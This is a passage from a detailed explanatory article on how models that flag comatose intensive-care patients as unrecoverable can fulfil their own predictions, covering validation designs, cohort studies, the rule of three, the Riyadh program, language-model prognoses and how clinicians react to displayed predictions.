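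It is also easier to find out what would have happened without a rescue than without a withdrawal. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that a hospital can evaluate a readmission model without bias by temporarily pausing preventive measures, such as phone calls after discharge. The equivalent for an unrecoverable flag is to keep treating the patients it marks. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley and colleagues (2020) propose the less drastic step of calculating no score for a random set of patients and retraining the model only on them. In the intensive-care example, this would restore the estimate of 20% for group B. However, the unscored patients lose any benefit the score might have brought.

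### If only some doctors follow the flag

So far we have assumed that every doctor follows the threshold. Suppose instead that doctors withdraw treatment from only some of the patients in group B, and choose them without regard to their real prospects of recovery.

| Share of B with treatment withdrawn | Survival in B | Extra deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 16.4% | 18 | 0.73 |
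| 50% | 11% | 45 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 5.6% | 72 | 0.81 |
| All | 2% | 90 | 0.84 |

Partial compliance reduces the harm, but it also shrinks the gap between predicted and observed survival that would warn of it. If doctors follow the flag for a fifth of B, the gap is 3.6 percentage points. With 500 patients, that is only just distinguishable from chance, and a smaller unit would probably miss it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations.

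Compliance may also rise as predicted survival falls. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from half of B when the predicted chance of survival is 20%, and from another 3% of the group for each point the prediction falls below that. The first refit gives 11%, and later ones give 6.1%, 3.5%, 2.1% and finally 2%. Each one-point fall in the prediction lowers survival by at most 0.54 points, so *ε* is below 1 and the convergence theorem applies. Retraining therefore converges, but to a model under which doctors withdraw treatment from everyone in B.

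Doctors might do better than this by overriding the flag for the right patients. Suppose they withdraw treatment from half of B, but use bedside judgement to choose patients whose chance of survival was 10% instead of 20%. This would cause 20 extra deaths instead of 45. The benefit depends on whether doctors have useful information that the model lacks and trust it when it conflicts with the flag.

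Other doctors may use the prediction to revise their beliefs about the treatment. *2-Step Agent* (2026) studies this kind of decision-maker. A doctor who sees a worse prediction than expected may decide the treatment works less well than they had thought, and withhold it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how earlier patients were treated. If they received very little treatment, heavier treatment might extend the new patient's life, but if they received the heaviest treatment available, palliative care may be best. A doctor who sees the refitted prediction of 2% for group B, and doesn't know that staff had withdrawn treatment from those patients, could easily take it as evidence that treatment fails.

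### More groups and a mixed earlier practice

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features and more varied treatment policies to future work. These matter because the link between harm and a rising AUC can fail once there are three groups. Suppose that 20 patients have a 60% chance of survival with treatment, 500 have a 20% chance and 500 have a 4% chance. Staff withdraw treatment from the two larger groups, and 2% of each survive. There are 100 more deaths, but the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.68. It falls because the model had correctly ranked the patients with a 20% chance above those with a 4% chance, and withdrawing treatment gave both groups the same survival rate. A falling AUC therefore does not prove that an unrecoverable flag is harmless.

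It is also unrealistic to assume that all coma patients used to receive treatment, since doctors were withdrawing it long before any model existed. Suppose they had already withdrawn treatment from 40% of group B. Survival in B would have been 12.8%, and a model trained on those records would predict that figure. If staff then withdrew treatment from the rest of B, 54 more patients would die. The calibration gap would be about 11 percentage points instead of 18, so the same final policy would raise less suspicion.

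The effects of different reactions to a flag can also cancel out. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from 100 patients in B and treat the other 400 more intensively. Of the 100, 2 survive instead of 20, and of the 400, 98 survive instead of 80. Survival in B is still 20%, so the model is calibrated both before and after launch. The theorem about calibration doesn't apply, because it assumes that everyone in a group receives the same treatment. A reviewer who relied on it here would wrongly conclude that the flag had changed nothing.

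### Estimating the effect before launch

To predict how a flag will affect its own accuracy, a hospital needs to know how patients' outcomes depend on the prediction their doctors see. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing this directly, before anyone trains a model, by assigning predictions to people at random and comparing the outcomes. Without randomisation, a worse outcome after a bad prognosis would not show that the prognosis had any effect, because doctors' own predictions depend on how ill the patient is.

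They also estimate how many people the test needs. If *α*<sub>0</sub> and *α*<sub>1</sub> are the outcome rates after the two predictions, and the test uses the usual 5% significance level, the minimum for each prediction is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*α*<sub>0</sub> + *α*<sub>1</sub>) − (*α*<sub>0</sub> + *α*<sub>1</sub>)²] / [2(*α*<sub>0</sub> − *α*<sub>1</sub>)²]

For group B, with survival of 20% or 2%, this gives 24 patients per prediction. The number rises to 125 if only half the doctors act on the flag, so that survival is 20% or 11%. For patients with a true survival chance of 1%, all of whom die if flagged, it is 383. Even these numbers are too low for a reliable test, because a test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where a given number of people is too small to detect the effect.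 Patients with a small but real chance of recovery can easily fall into one of these regions.

One of the models they test, from Adam and colleagues, assumes that a prediction changes the outcome only when it is wrong, as it was for Blake but not for Avery in Mertens's example. Under this assumption, a flag that is usually right has a small average effect, which is hard to detect even though each mistake is fatal.

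It would be unethical to run this test with flags that mark patients as unrecoverable, because doctors would be told at random that patients have no hope. Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise that such experiments may be unethical in health care. A hospital can still use the formula to plan a study that randomises whether clinicians see a genuine prediction. It can also repeat the intensive-care calculation with its own estimates of survival with treatment, survival after withdrawal and the share of doctors who would comply. Survival with treatment is the hardest to estimate, because the estimate has to come from flagged patients whose treatment continued.

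## Measuring accuracy in patients whose treatment continued

Developers usually test a model on patients whose data they did not use to build it (a validation set). This test reveals a mistaken flag only if the flagged patient recovers, which withdrawing treatment usually prevents. Adding patients or using another hospital's records does not solve this problem if the doctors treating those patients also withdraw treatment in similar cases.

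A useful test of the model's accuracy needs patients whom it flags as unrecoverable but whose treatment continues anyway. Hiding the flag from doctors does not ensure this, because they may reach the same conclusion from the same scans and EEGs and stop treatment. Researchers have found or created groups of such patients in several ways, each with a different weakness.

| Design | What it keeps out of the results | What can still hide a false flag |
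|---|---|---|
| Analyse only patients without early withdrawal | Deaths soon after a decision to stop treatment | Some of the patients left out might have recovered |
| Study places where withdrawal is rare | Most decisions to stop treatment | Milder limits on care, and differences from the hospital that wants to use the flag |
| Hide a test result from the treating team | The influence of that test | Withdrawals based on other tests that make the same mistakes |
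| Delay the decision | Withdrawals before late awakening | Withdrawals after the delay |
| Run the model silently | The influence of the model | Withdrawals based on doctors' own judgement |

### Delay and silence

Doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin usually observed coma patients for at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, studied EEGs recorded at the hospital 5 to 14 days after cardiac arrest. Among 127 patients who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day, 18 had EEGs with almost no background activity and no abnormal discharges. Seventeen had poor outcomes. The other, a 67-year-old woman whose heart had stopped because of a clot in the lung, had a favourable outcome, although her sedation had ended four and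 a half days before the recording.

The Charité doctors also continued treating some patients with poor test results, who left intensive care in a coma or awake but unresponsive. Doerrfuss and colleagues report no unexpected late recovery in long-term follow-up, which they take as a sign that self-fulfilling prognoses were unlikely. This evidence is useful, but its strength depends on the number of patients, which they describe only as a "relevant subset".

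In silent testing, a model runs on live patients but staff do not see its predictions. This keeps the model from influencing care and tests whether it works with the data available at the time. Doctors can still withdraw treatment for their own reasons. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 coma patients would recover with continued treatment and that the model flags 10 of those 200, a false-positive rate of 5%. Doctors withdraw treatment from six of the ten because the EEG looks hopeless to them too. That leaves 194 recoveries, four of them flagged, so the silent test measures a false-positive rate of about 2%.

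A silent test is therefore more convincing in a hospital where staff rarely withdraw treatment, or withdraw it late. Whoever runs the test should still record every withdrawal and report how many flagged patients stayed on treatment. Experts can review the cases where treatment was withdrawn, but their estimates of who would have recovered can't replace observed recoveries.

### A German cohort without early withdrawal

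Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed adults who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and were no longer sedated. Eight German hospitals enrolled the patients between 2014 and 2017. Of 149 eligible patients, the researchers excluded 39 whose treatment stopped within 28 days and nine whose outcome they could not trace, leaving 101.

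A year after the arrest, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability. The other 68 had a poor outcome; 43 had died and 25 were alive with more severe disability. At least a quarter of the survivors examined in the poor-outcome group had the highest possible score on a scale of consciousness, so some of the 25 were clearly awake. A correct prediction of "poor outcome" in this study therefore does not always mean the patient died or never woke.

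The researchers assessed four signs of severe brain injury: absent pupil and corneal reflexes; a highly malignant EEG, which is nearly flat or alternates between bursts and near-silence; no response in the brain's cortex when a nerve in either arm was stimulated; and a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release. The table shows how often patients who later recovered had each sign, based on their last available result in each period.

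| Sign | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil and corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Highly malignant EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
| No cortical response to nerve stimulation | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| NSE of at least 90 µg/l | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
| Two or more of these signs | 1 of 30 (3%) | 0 of 33 |

The only patient who recovered despite two bad signs had absent reflexes and a malignant EEG in the first week. The response to nerve stimulation was present and the NSE level was below the cut-off. By the second week, both bad signs had gone.

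When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result from the two weeks instead of the last, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for the reflexes and from 0% to 10% for EEG. A model that reads a single early EEG could therefore make errors that a later recording would correct.

Patients' first score on the behavioural scale of consciousness did not distinguish those who would recover from the rest, but adding their best score from the first two weeks to a model that used age, reflexes, EEG and NSE raised the model's cross-validated AUC from 0.888 to 0.925. The best score was not reliable enough alone, since a score of three or lower had a false-positive rate of 9%.

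A cautious rule also leaves many patients without a firm prediction. Of the 66 patients who had a poor outcome and at least two different tests, requiring two or more bad signs identified only 16 by day 14 and gave no firm prediction for the other 50.

### The 39 patients left out

Some of the 39 excluded patients might have recovered if treatment had continued. If two of them would have recovered despite having two bad signs, the false-positive rate would be 2 of 35, or about 6%, instead of zero.

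Goetze and colleagues compared the excluded patients with those who stayed on treatment. The groups were similar at enrolment but diverged within two weeks.

| Within 14 days | Treatment withdrawn | Poor outcome on treatment | Good outcome on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median NSE (µg/l) | 81.6 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
| No cortical response to nerve stimulation | 48% | 7% | 0% |
| Median best score for consciousness (0 to 23) | 1 | 4 | 17 |

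They also applied their model to the 30 excluded patients with complete data. It gave 27 of them at least a 90% probability of a poor outcome. The other three had reassuring brain tests but more illness in other organs, so Goetze and colleagues think their doctors probably stopped treatment for other reasons. One of these three, aged 36, had a 20% predicted probability of a poor outcome and survived for 90 days.

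This comparison makes it unlikely that doctors withdrew treatment from many patients with good test results. It gives much less evidence about whether the tests are wrong for a few patients. A patient with two bad signs who could have recovered would look like the rest of the withdrawal group, and the model would predict a poor outcome with high probability. The model was also trained on only 74 patients, few of whom had results as extreme as those in the withdrawal group.

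The results for patients who stayed in the study have other weaknesses. The tests were part of routine care, so treating teams and families knew the results. They had chosen to continue treatment for at least four weeks, but may have limited it later or declined to treat a new complication. The study did not systematically record these later decisions or causes of death. Teams and families may also have continued treatment because they saw hopeful signs at the bedside that the tests missed, which would make recovery more common than among similar patients elsewhere. These biases work in opposite directions, and the data aren't enough to tell which is larger.

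Incomplete testing left fewer opportunities for error. All 33 patients who recovered had results for reflexes and NSE by day 14, but only 20 had a usable EEG, and the researchers did not include brain imaging. More tests might have shown a second bad sign in someone who recovered.

Goetze and colleagues support their main result with two cohorts from places where treatment was rarely or never withdrawn, a South Korean registry and an Italian study. Neither found a false positive for any recommended pair of bad signs. This agreement is the best reason to trust the combination of tests, because these results don't depend on excluding patients whose German doctors had stopped treatment. It only supports those tests when they are read in a particular way, so an AI model that combines them differently would need its own evidence.

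### What "no false positives" can prove

A test that has made no mistakes so far may still make them. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives among *n* patients who recover is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation, the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the German cohort, *n* is 33 and the limit is about 9%. The true rate may well be much lower, but 33 recoveries are too few to rule out a test that wrongly predicts no recovery for one in every eleven or twelve people who would recover. The paper's own interval goes up to 11% because it is two-sided.

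| Recoveries with no false positive | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of patients who recovered matters most, and it can be small even in a large study. A third of the German patients recovered, so finding 300 recoveries would take about 900 coma patients whose treatment continued. Goetze and colleagues screened 670 patients to find 101, which suggests that finding 900 would require screening about 6,000. Several countries would probably have to pool their data, using the same definitions and a model that stays fixed throughout.

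A family is more likely to ask how many flagged patients recover, which is a different quantity. Sixteen German patients had two or more bad signs at day 14, and none recovered. With so few patients, the upper limit for the share who recover is 17%. A report on a flag that marks patients as unrecoverable should give both limits and the number of patients used to calculate each.

### The Riyadh Intensive Care Program

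An early computer program for predicting death in intensive care had a perfect record that did not last. Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, calculated a daily severity score for patients at a hospital in Riyadh and raised it when organs failed. They used the first 100 patients to set the program's rules. For example, it predicted death if the first day's score was above 35, or if a later score rose by more than 2.5 points in a day to above 27.

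Chang and colleagues then tested the rules on the next 210 patients and kept the predictions out of decisions to withdraw treatment, as in a silent test. The program predicted 37 of the 72 deaths and made no false predictions of death. Applying the rule of three to all 210 patients, they estimated the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4% (3/210). But only the 138 survivors could have had a false prediction of death, so the upper limit on that risk among survivors is 2.2% (3/138). The upper limit on the share of flagged patients who would survive is about 8% (3/37).

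The researchers estimated that stopping treatment on the day of each prediction would have saved 249 days in intensive care across all 310 patients. They broke their rule against disclosing predictions once, when doctors judged a patient hopeless. The team used the model to justify continuing full treatment, and the patient survived.

Errors appeared in larger studies. *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis* (Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues, 1992) applied the program to data from 1,155 patients at a teaching hospital, of whom 209 died. Its specificity was 99.8%, but its sensitivity was only 14.8%, so it predicted about 31 of the deaths. The program also made three false predictions of death late in the series. Jacobs and colleagues thought these might be connected with a change in the unit's antibiotic policy. If so, better treatment had made the program's rules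 out of date, and the unit found out because it was still treating the patients the program had flagged.

Three false predictions and 31 correct ones mean that about 9% of flagged patients survived. The specificity of 99.8% implies two errors instead of three, which would make it 6%. Both are far higher than 0.2%, the share of survivors whom the program had flagged. If *R* patients recover and *D* do not, then

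share of flagged patients who recover = FPR × *R* / (FPR × *R* + sensitivity × *D*)

where FPR is the false-positive rate. The hospital had more than four survivors for every death, and the program missed most of the deaths, so even a few errors made up a noticeable share of the flags.

The program did much worse in Scotland. Hope and Plenderleith (1995), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program mortality prediction algorithm*, tested it on 617 patients in Glasgow. Of the 119 patients it predicted would die, 24 (20%) recovered enough to go home, although the false-positive rate was 5.2%. Most of the errors came from the rules that followed changes in the daily score, because each day's score adds another chance of a false alarm. Hope and Plenderleith concluded that the error rate was too high for the program to be used in decisions about individual patients.

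A later version also used the intensity of each patient's treatment as a measure of cost, and could indicate when that cost was out of proportion to the chance of survival. According to *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine*, the program had a reputation for 99.9% accuracy, and its introduction in German units set off a debate among doctors, ethicists and politicians. The Glasgow result shows that the 99.9% figure was a poor guide to the program's accuracy in the patients it flagged.

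### The same arithmetic in newer models

*Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes a model that flags a transplant patient if the predicted risk of death within a week exceeds 50% at any time in the first 100 days. The model has an AUC of 0.95 and a specificity of 92%, but it raises about one false alert for every correct one.

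*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* flagged the 10% of intensive-care stays with the highest predicted risk. Between 33% and 38% of the flagged patients survived in the Boston data used to build the model, as did 52% in data from other American hospitals. Developers set *APRICOT-Mamba*, another intensive-care model, so that one flag in three was correct. At that setting, it detected 88% of deaths in a group of patients followed forward in time.

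These rates can be acceptable for an alarm that brings help, but they would be indefensible for one used to justify withdrawing treatment. They may also overstate accuracy if some of the flagged patients died after staff limited treatment.

### The 72-hour rule

Sedatives and the early effects of the arrest can make a brain look worse than it is, so guidelines recommend waiting. *The neurological phoenix* describes the procedure in the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025). Doctors begin the assessment at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, in patients who still do not obey commands. They first rule out other causes, such as sedation, low body temperature or very low blood pressure. A poor outcome is likely only if at least two of six signs are present: the four in the German study, continuous muscle jerks within 72 hours,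 and widespread damage on a brain scan. If the result is unclear, doctors keep observing the patient.

*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes the false-positive rate of these criteria as near zero in European and Asian studies. But the German result does not apply directly to the current guidelines, which count an NSE level above 60 µg/l as a bad sign. Goetze and colleagues used 90 because earlier research had found some false positives at 60. The guidelines also now cover anyone who does not obey commands, while the 2021 version covered only patients with much weaker movement responses. Some of the newly included patients probably have better prospects.

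Large trials use similar rules so that doctors' expectations do not distort the comparison between treatments. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä et al., 2025) describes the protocol of one part of STEPCARE, an international trial with a planned 3,500 participants. At 72 hours after randomisation, an experienced doctor assesses every participant who is still in intensive care and not awake. This doctor does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Before the assessment, staff may withdraw treatment if they learn of an advance directive or a serious illness such as widespread cancer, or if continuing would be unethical because several organs have failed irreversibly, but not because they expect a poor recovery.

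These safeguards prevent doctors from withdrawing treatment very early and stop the assessor's view of the trial treatment from influencing the prognosis. But the treating team still sees the prognosis and can then stop treatment. The trial's results on temperature control can therefore be sound even if some of the prognoses were self-fulfilling.

Many patients also never have the formal assessment. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* covers TTM2, an earlier trial of cooling after cardiac arrest, in which staff formally assessed 881 patients at a median of 110 hours. They later withdrew treatment from 324 of them, at a median of 141 hours. They also withdrew it from 345 of the 948 patients who never had this assessment, at a median of 53 hours. A poor neurological prognosis was less often the reason in the second group, so many of those withdrawals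 may have fallen under the permitted exceptions. Even so, more than half of all withdrawals happened without the formal assessment. Anyone who uses trial data to validate a flag should check each withdrawal rather than assume that the protocol prevented the early ones.

### Prognoses from language models

General-purpose language models can also estimate a patient's chances, often without training on patient outcomes. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* summarises a study in which GPT-4 predicted death in hospital after cardiac arrest with an AUC of 0.85, similar to traditional scores. Studies from 2026 used newer models and looked more closely at the errors.

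Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 patients admitted to intensive care with a brain haemorrhage. Of these patients, 86 died in hospital. They tried four prompts and compared the results with those of XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals. The last column is calculated from their figures.

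| Method, flagging a risk of 50% or more | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 58% | 95% | 25% |
| Language model, plain prompt | 0.874 | 97% | 56% | 65% |
| With example cases | 0.861 | 99% | 38% | 72% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 90% | 65% | 61% |
| With both | 0.864 | 90% | 67% | 60% |

The language model ranked patients fairly well but predicted a high risk of death for far too many of them. Changing the prompt barely affected the AUC but greatly changed which patients crossed the threshold. All the example cases were patients who had died, which may explain why adding them alone made the model's predictions more pessimistic. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt once, with all 435 patients in a single batch, so the study can't show how much the answers would vary between runs.

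*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a newer model, GPT-5.5, with two intensive-care specialists on a related task: predicting which patients would later develop a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain. The model did about as well as the specialists, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 compared with their 0.71 to 0.76. Doctors can respond to this complication by treating the patient, so the result gives little guidance on when treatment is hopeless.

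Calibration is also a problem in cancer. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) compared models' predicted survival times with actual outcomes, and rejected adequate calibration for most combinations of model, cancer type and patient group. The paper advises caution when using such estimates to tell patients their prognosis.

A doctor's review may not catch a model's errors. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested an AI agent that reads patients' records and predicts whether they will be alive in 90 days. It was wrong in 2,247 of 8,570 cases (26%). Three intensive-care clinicians also made predictions for 72 of the cases, a sample that over-represented the agent's errors. At least two of the clinicians were also wrong in 20 of the 33 cases that the agent got wrong, and all three were wrong in ten. Some of these patients' outcomes may have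 been unpredictable. But if doctors and a model tend to misjudge the same patients, doctors will sometimes withdraw treatment from patients whose recovery would have shown that the model was wrong.

The brain-haemorrhage study counted every death in hospital and the agent study every death within 90 days, so neither measured recovery under continued treatment. A language model used to flag patients as unrecoverable would need the same test as any other model, with the prompt, threshold and model version fixed in advance. Changing the prompt afterwards would require a new test, since a change of prompt alone raised specificity from 38% to 67% in the haemorrhage study.

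## Choosing what clinicians see

A hospital can display the same model output as a label such as "unrecoverable", a probability, or a prompt to reassess the patient. Staff may treat the patient differently in each case, so a flag that passes its accuracy tests can still do harm through its wording. The hospital also has to decide whether to show the output at all, who sees it and when, how to express uncertainty, and what action to suggest.

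### Whether to show anything

For *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues surveyed 38 neurocritical care staff in September 2025. Of these, 65% thought AI tools could help in discussions about withdrawing treatment and the goals of care. They hoped for less variation between clinicians (58%) and more accurate prognoses (45%). But 87% worried that staff would rely on the tools too much, and 76% worried about errors in the existing data and publications. These are the opinions of a small group, and experiments are a better guide to whether staff would rely on the tools too much.

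People often accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

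Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulated ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 of them to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for six mannequin patients with sepsis, before and after seeing AI advice. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme and told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. A doctor can also compare a dangerous dose with the blood pressure on the monitor, but a mistaken prognosis is harder to catch because nothing at the bedside shows what would happen after weeks of further treatment.

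In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, the three intensive-care clinicians also reviewed the AI agent's predictions of death within 90 days. They rated the predictions as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews (84%), although 33 of the 72 predictions were wrong. Even if they rated every correct prediction as defensible, they must have done the same in at least 65 of the 99 reviews of wrong predictions. This is another reason not to rely on a doctor's review to catch mistaken flags, though it does not show that the clinicians were careless, because a reasonable prediction can turn out wrong.

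A hospital could show only hopeful predictions, as De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed for their EEG model. This avoids telling anyone that a patient is beyond recovery. But if staff see a message for some patients saying they may wake, they will probably learn to treat its absence as bad news. The hospital would need to tell staff how many patients recover without the message ever appearing.

### Who sees it, and when

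Showing a flag only to senior doctors might reduce deference, but the evidence is mixed. Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior doctors in how often they stopped unsafe advice, and the juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% compared with 28%). Nurses are likely to see a flag too if it appears on a shared screen. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. Seniority therefore matters less than whether someone who has examined the patient has the time and standing to disagree.

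Relatives and patients may not want a figure. In interviews for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, family doctors in training thought that patients should choose whether to hear an AI estimate of how long they had left. In *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model*, stroke patients preferred a conversation to just seeing the model's output, and one objected that nobody can say what 90% really means. Relatives may also adjust the number they hear. Pallimed's *Mastodon Randomized! Trial! of Prognotic Disclosure Methods!* (2010), a commentary on a trial of ways to disclose a prognosis, reports that participants overestimated the patient's chance of survival about twofold, even when they were told it was 10%. A doctor can ask what a family has understood, which is a good reason not to send the flag directly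 to the family.

The timing affects how strongly an estimate influences the doctor. Researchers measure this influence as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a doctor gives to advice runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 among people assessing pathology images, and a stronger effect under time pressure. With that weight, a doctor who first thought a patient had a 10% chance of recovery and then saw an estimate of 2% would settle on about 6%.

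One precaution is to hide the AI's output until the doctor has recorded a prognosis. The title of *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* states the result of a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The benefit probably extends to doctors, but recording a prognosis can itself affect care. GeriPal's *talking about withdrawal of life sustaining treatments* describes a trial by Turnbull and colleagues, in which 630 intensive-care doctors considered ten versions of a patient on a ventilator. Some had to write down how well they expected the patient to function in three months. In every version, these doctors were the most willing to raise the possibility of withdrawing life support. The effect was clearest when the prognosis was uncertain.

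In a later simulation, 116 intensive-care doctors met an actor playing a patient's daughter. Answering questions about prognosis beforehand made them more likely to tell her that her father might die, but no more likely to offer care focused on comfort. Recording a doctor's first estimate is still worthwhile because it lets the hospital see how much the flag changed it. For coma after cardiac arrest, neither the form nor the flag should appear until the 72 hours that guidelines require have passed.

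### A label or a number

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, tested how the form of a prediction affects doctors. They gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer, one each with a good, intermediate and poor prognosis. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss the patient's wishes for future treatment (advance care planning). They then saw the same case with one added sentence from a made-up algorithm and answered again.

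The sentence took one of three forms. An absolute prediction gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months. A reference-dependent prediction compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, for example "in comparison to your entire panel, he has a poor prognosis". The third form gave both. The study used a 3 × 3 design, with three cases and three forms, and each oncologist saw every form once, in random order. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of the survival time from a published lung cancer index, which they had updated with advice from specialists.

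| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Case only | 54.9% | |
| Comparison with other patients | 56.8% | +2.0 |
| Range in months | 82.3% | +27.4 |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 |

The comparison alone made no detectable difference. A doctor who saw a similar label in intensive care, such as "among the sickest 5% in this unit", would not know from it whether the chance of recovery was 1% or 20%. This is a good reason to give a probability.

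The gain in accuracy also shows how readily doctors adopt a number. The researchers centred each of the algorithm's ranges on the survival time that counted as correct. For a patient expected to live 21 months, any estimate from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so an oncologist who copied the algorithm's range of 18 to 24 months would be right. If the algorithm had been wrong, following it would have made the estimates worse. In the case with a poor prognosis, the algorithm also made the oncologists' estimates more alike, so fewer of them would question a mistaken flag.

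After seeing the prediction, clinicians changed only two of 153 recommendations on advance care planning (1.3%) and one of 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

That result is weak reassurance for intensive care. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, and for the patient with a poor prognosis, 98% of the oncologists already recommended planning and 94% palliative care, so there was little room for an increase. The oncologists had also committed themselves to an answer moments earlier. Both steps add to a patient's care, whereas flagging a patient as unrecoverable may lead staff to take treatment away, usually from someone who cannot speak. A small change would also matter far more in intensive care. If a flag changed the decision for 1% of 1,000 ventilated patients, it would affect ten people, some of whom might have recovered.

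The study is better evidence of how doctors interpret a prediction than of how they act on it. Its lesson about absolute numbers probably applies to other specialties, provided the number is correct.

### How to show uncertainty

A single figure can look more certain than it is. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, AI experts wanted clinicians to see an uncertainty band. The clinicians found the AUC hard to apply to practice, and some preferred measures such as sensitivity and specificity. When a system flags patients as unrecoverable, the most useful figures would be how many flagged patients stayed on treatment during testing and how many of those patients recovered.

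A range displayed with an estimate can still leave out the largest source of uncertainty. In the earlier example of 400 patients with the same bad sign, counting every withdrawal as a failure to recover gives an estimate of 2.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%. Excluding the withdrawals gives 25%, far outside that interval. The interval covers only chance variation, so the display should also show how the estimate changes under other plausible assumptions about the withdrawals.

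Schoeffer and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty when experts have disagreed about similar cases, or when the prediction depends on arbitrary design choices. The system could then display a request for a second opinion instead of a prognosis. This would often apply to patients near the 1% threshold, because experts who reviewed cardiac arrest deaths often disagreed about such patients.

### What action to suggest

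Describing a risk seems safer than telling doctors what to do, and there is some evidence for this. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Some saw advice from a model the researchers had biased against Black and Muslim men. When the model recommended calling the police, clinicians had 2.8 times the odds of doing so. When the same output appeared as a flag for risk of violence, it had no detectable effect. Clinicians weren't simply ignoring flags, because a similar flag from an unbiased model did influence them (odds ratio about 1.6).

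A newer critical care experiment suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American doctors chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. Each doctor saw either one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few to avoid. Five specialists had already scored every option.

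| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

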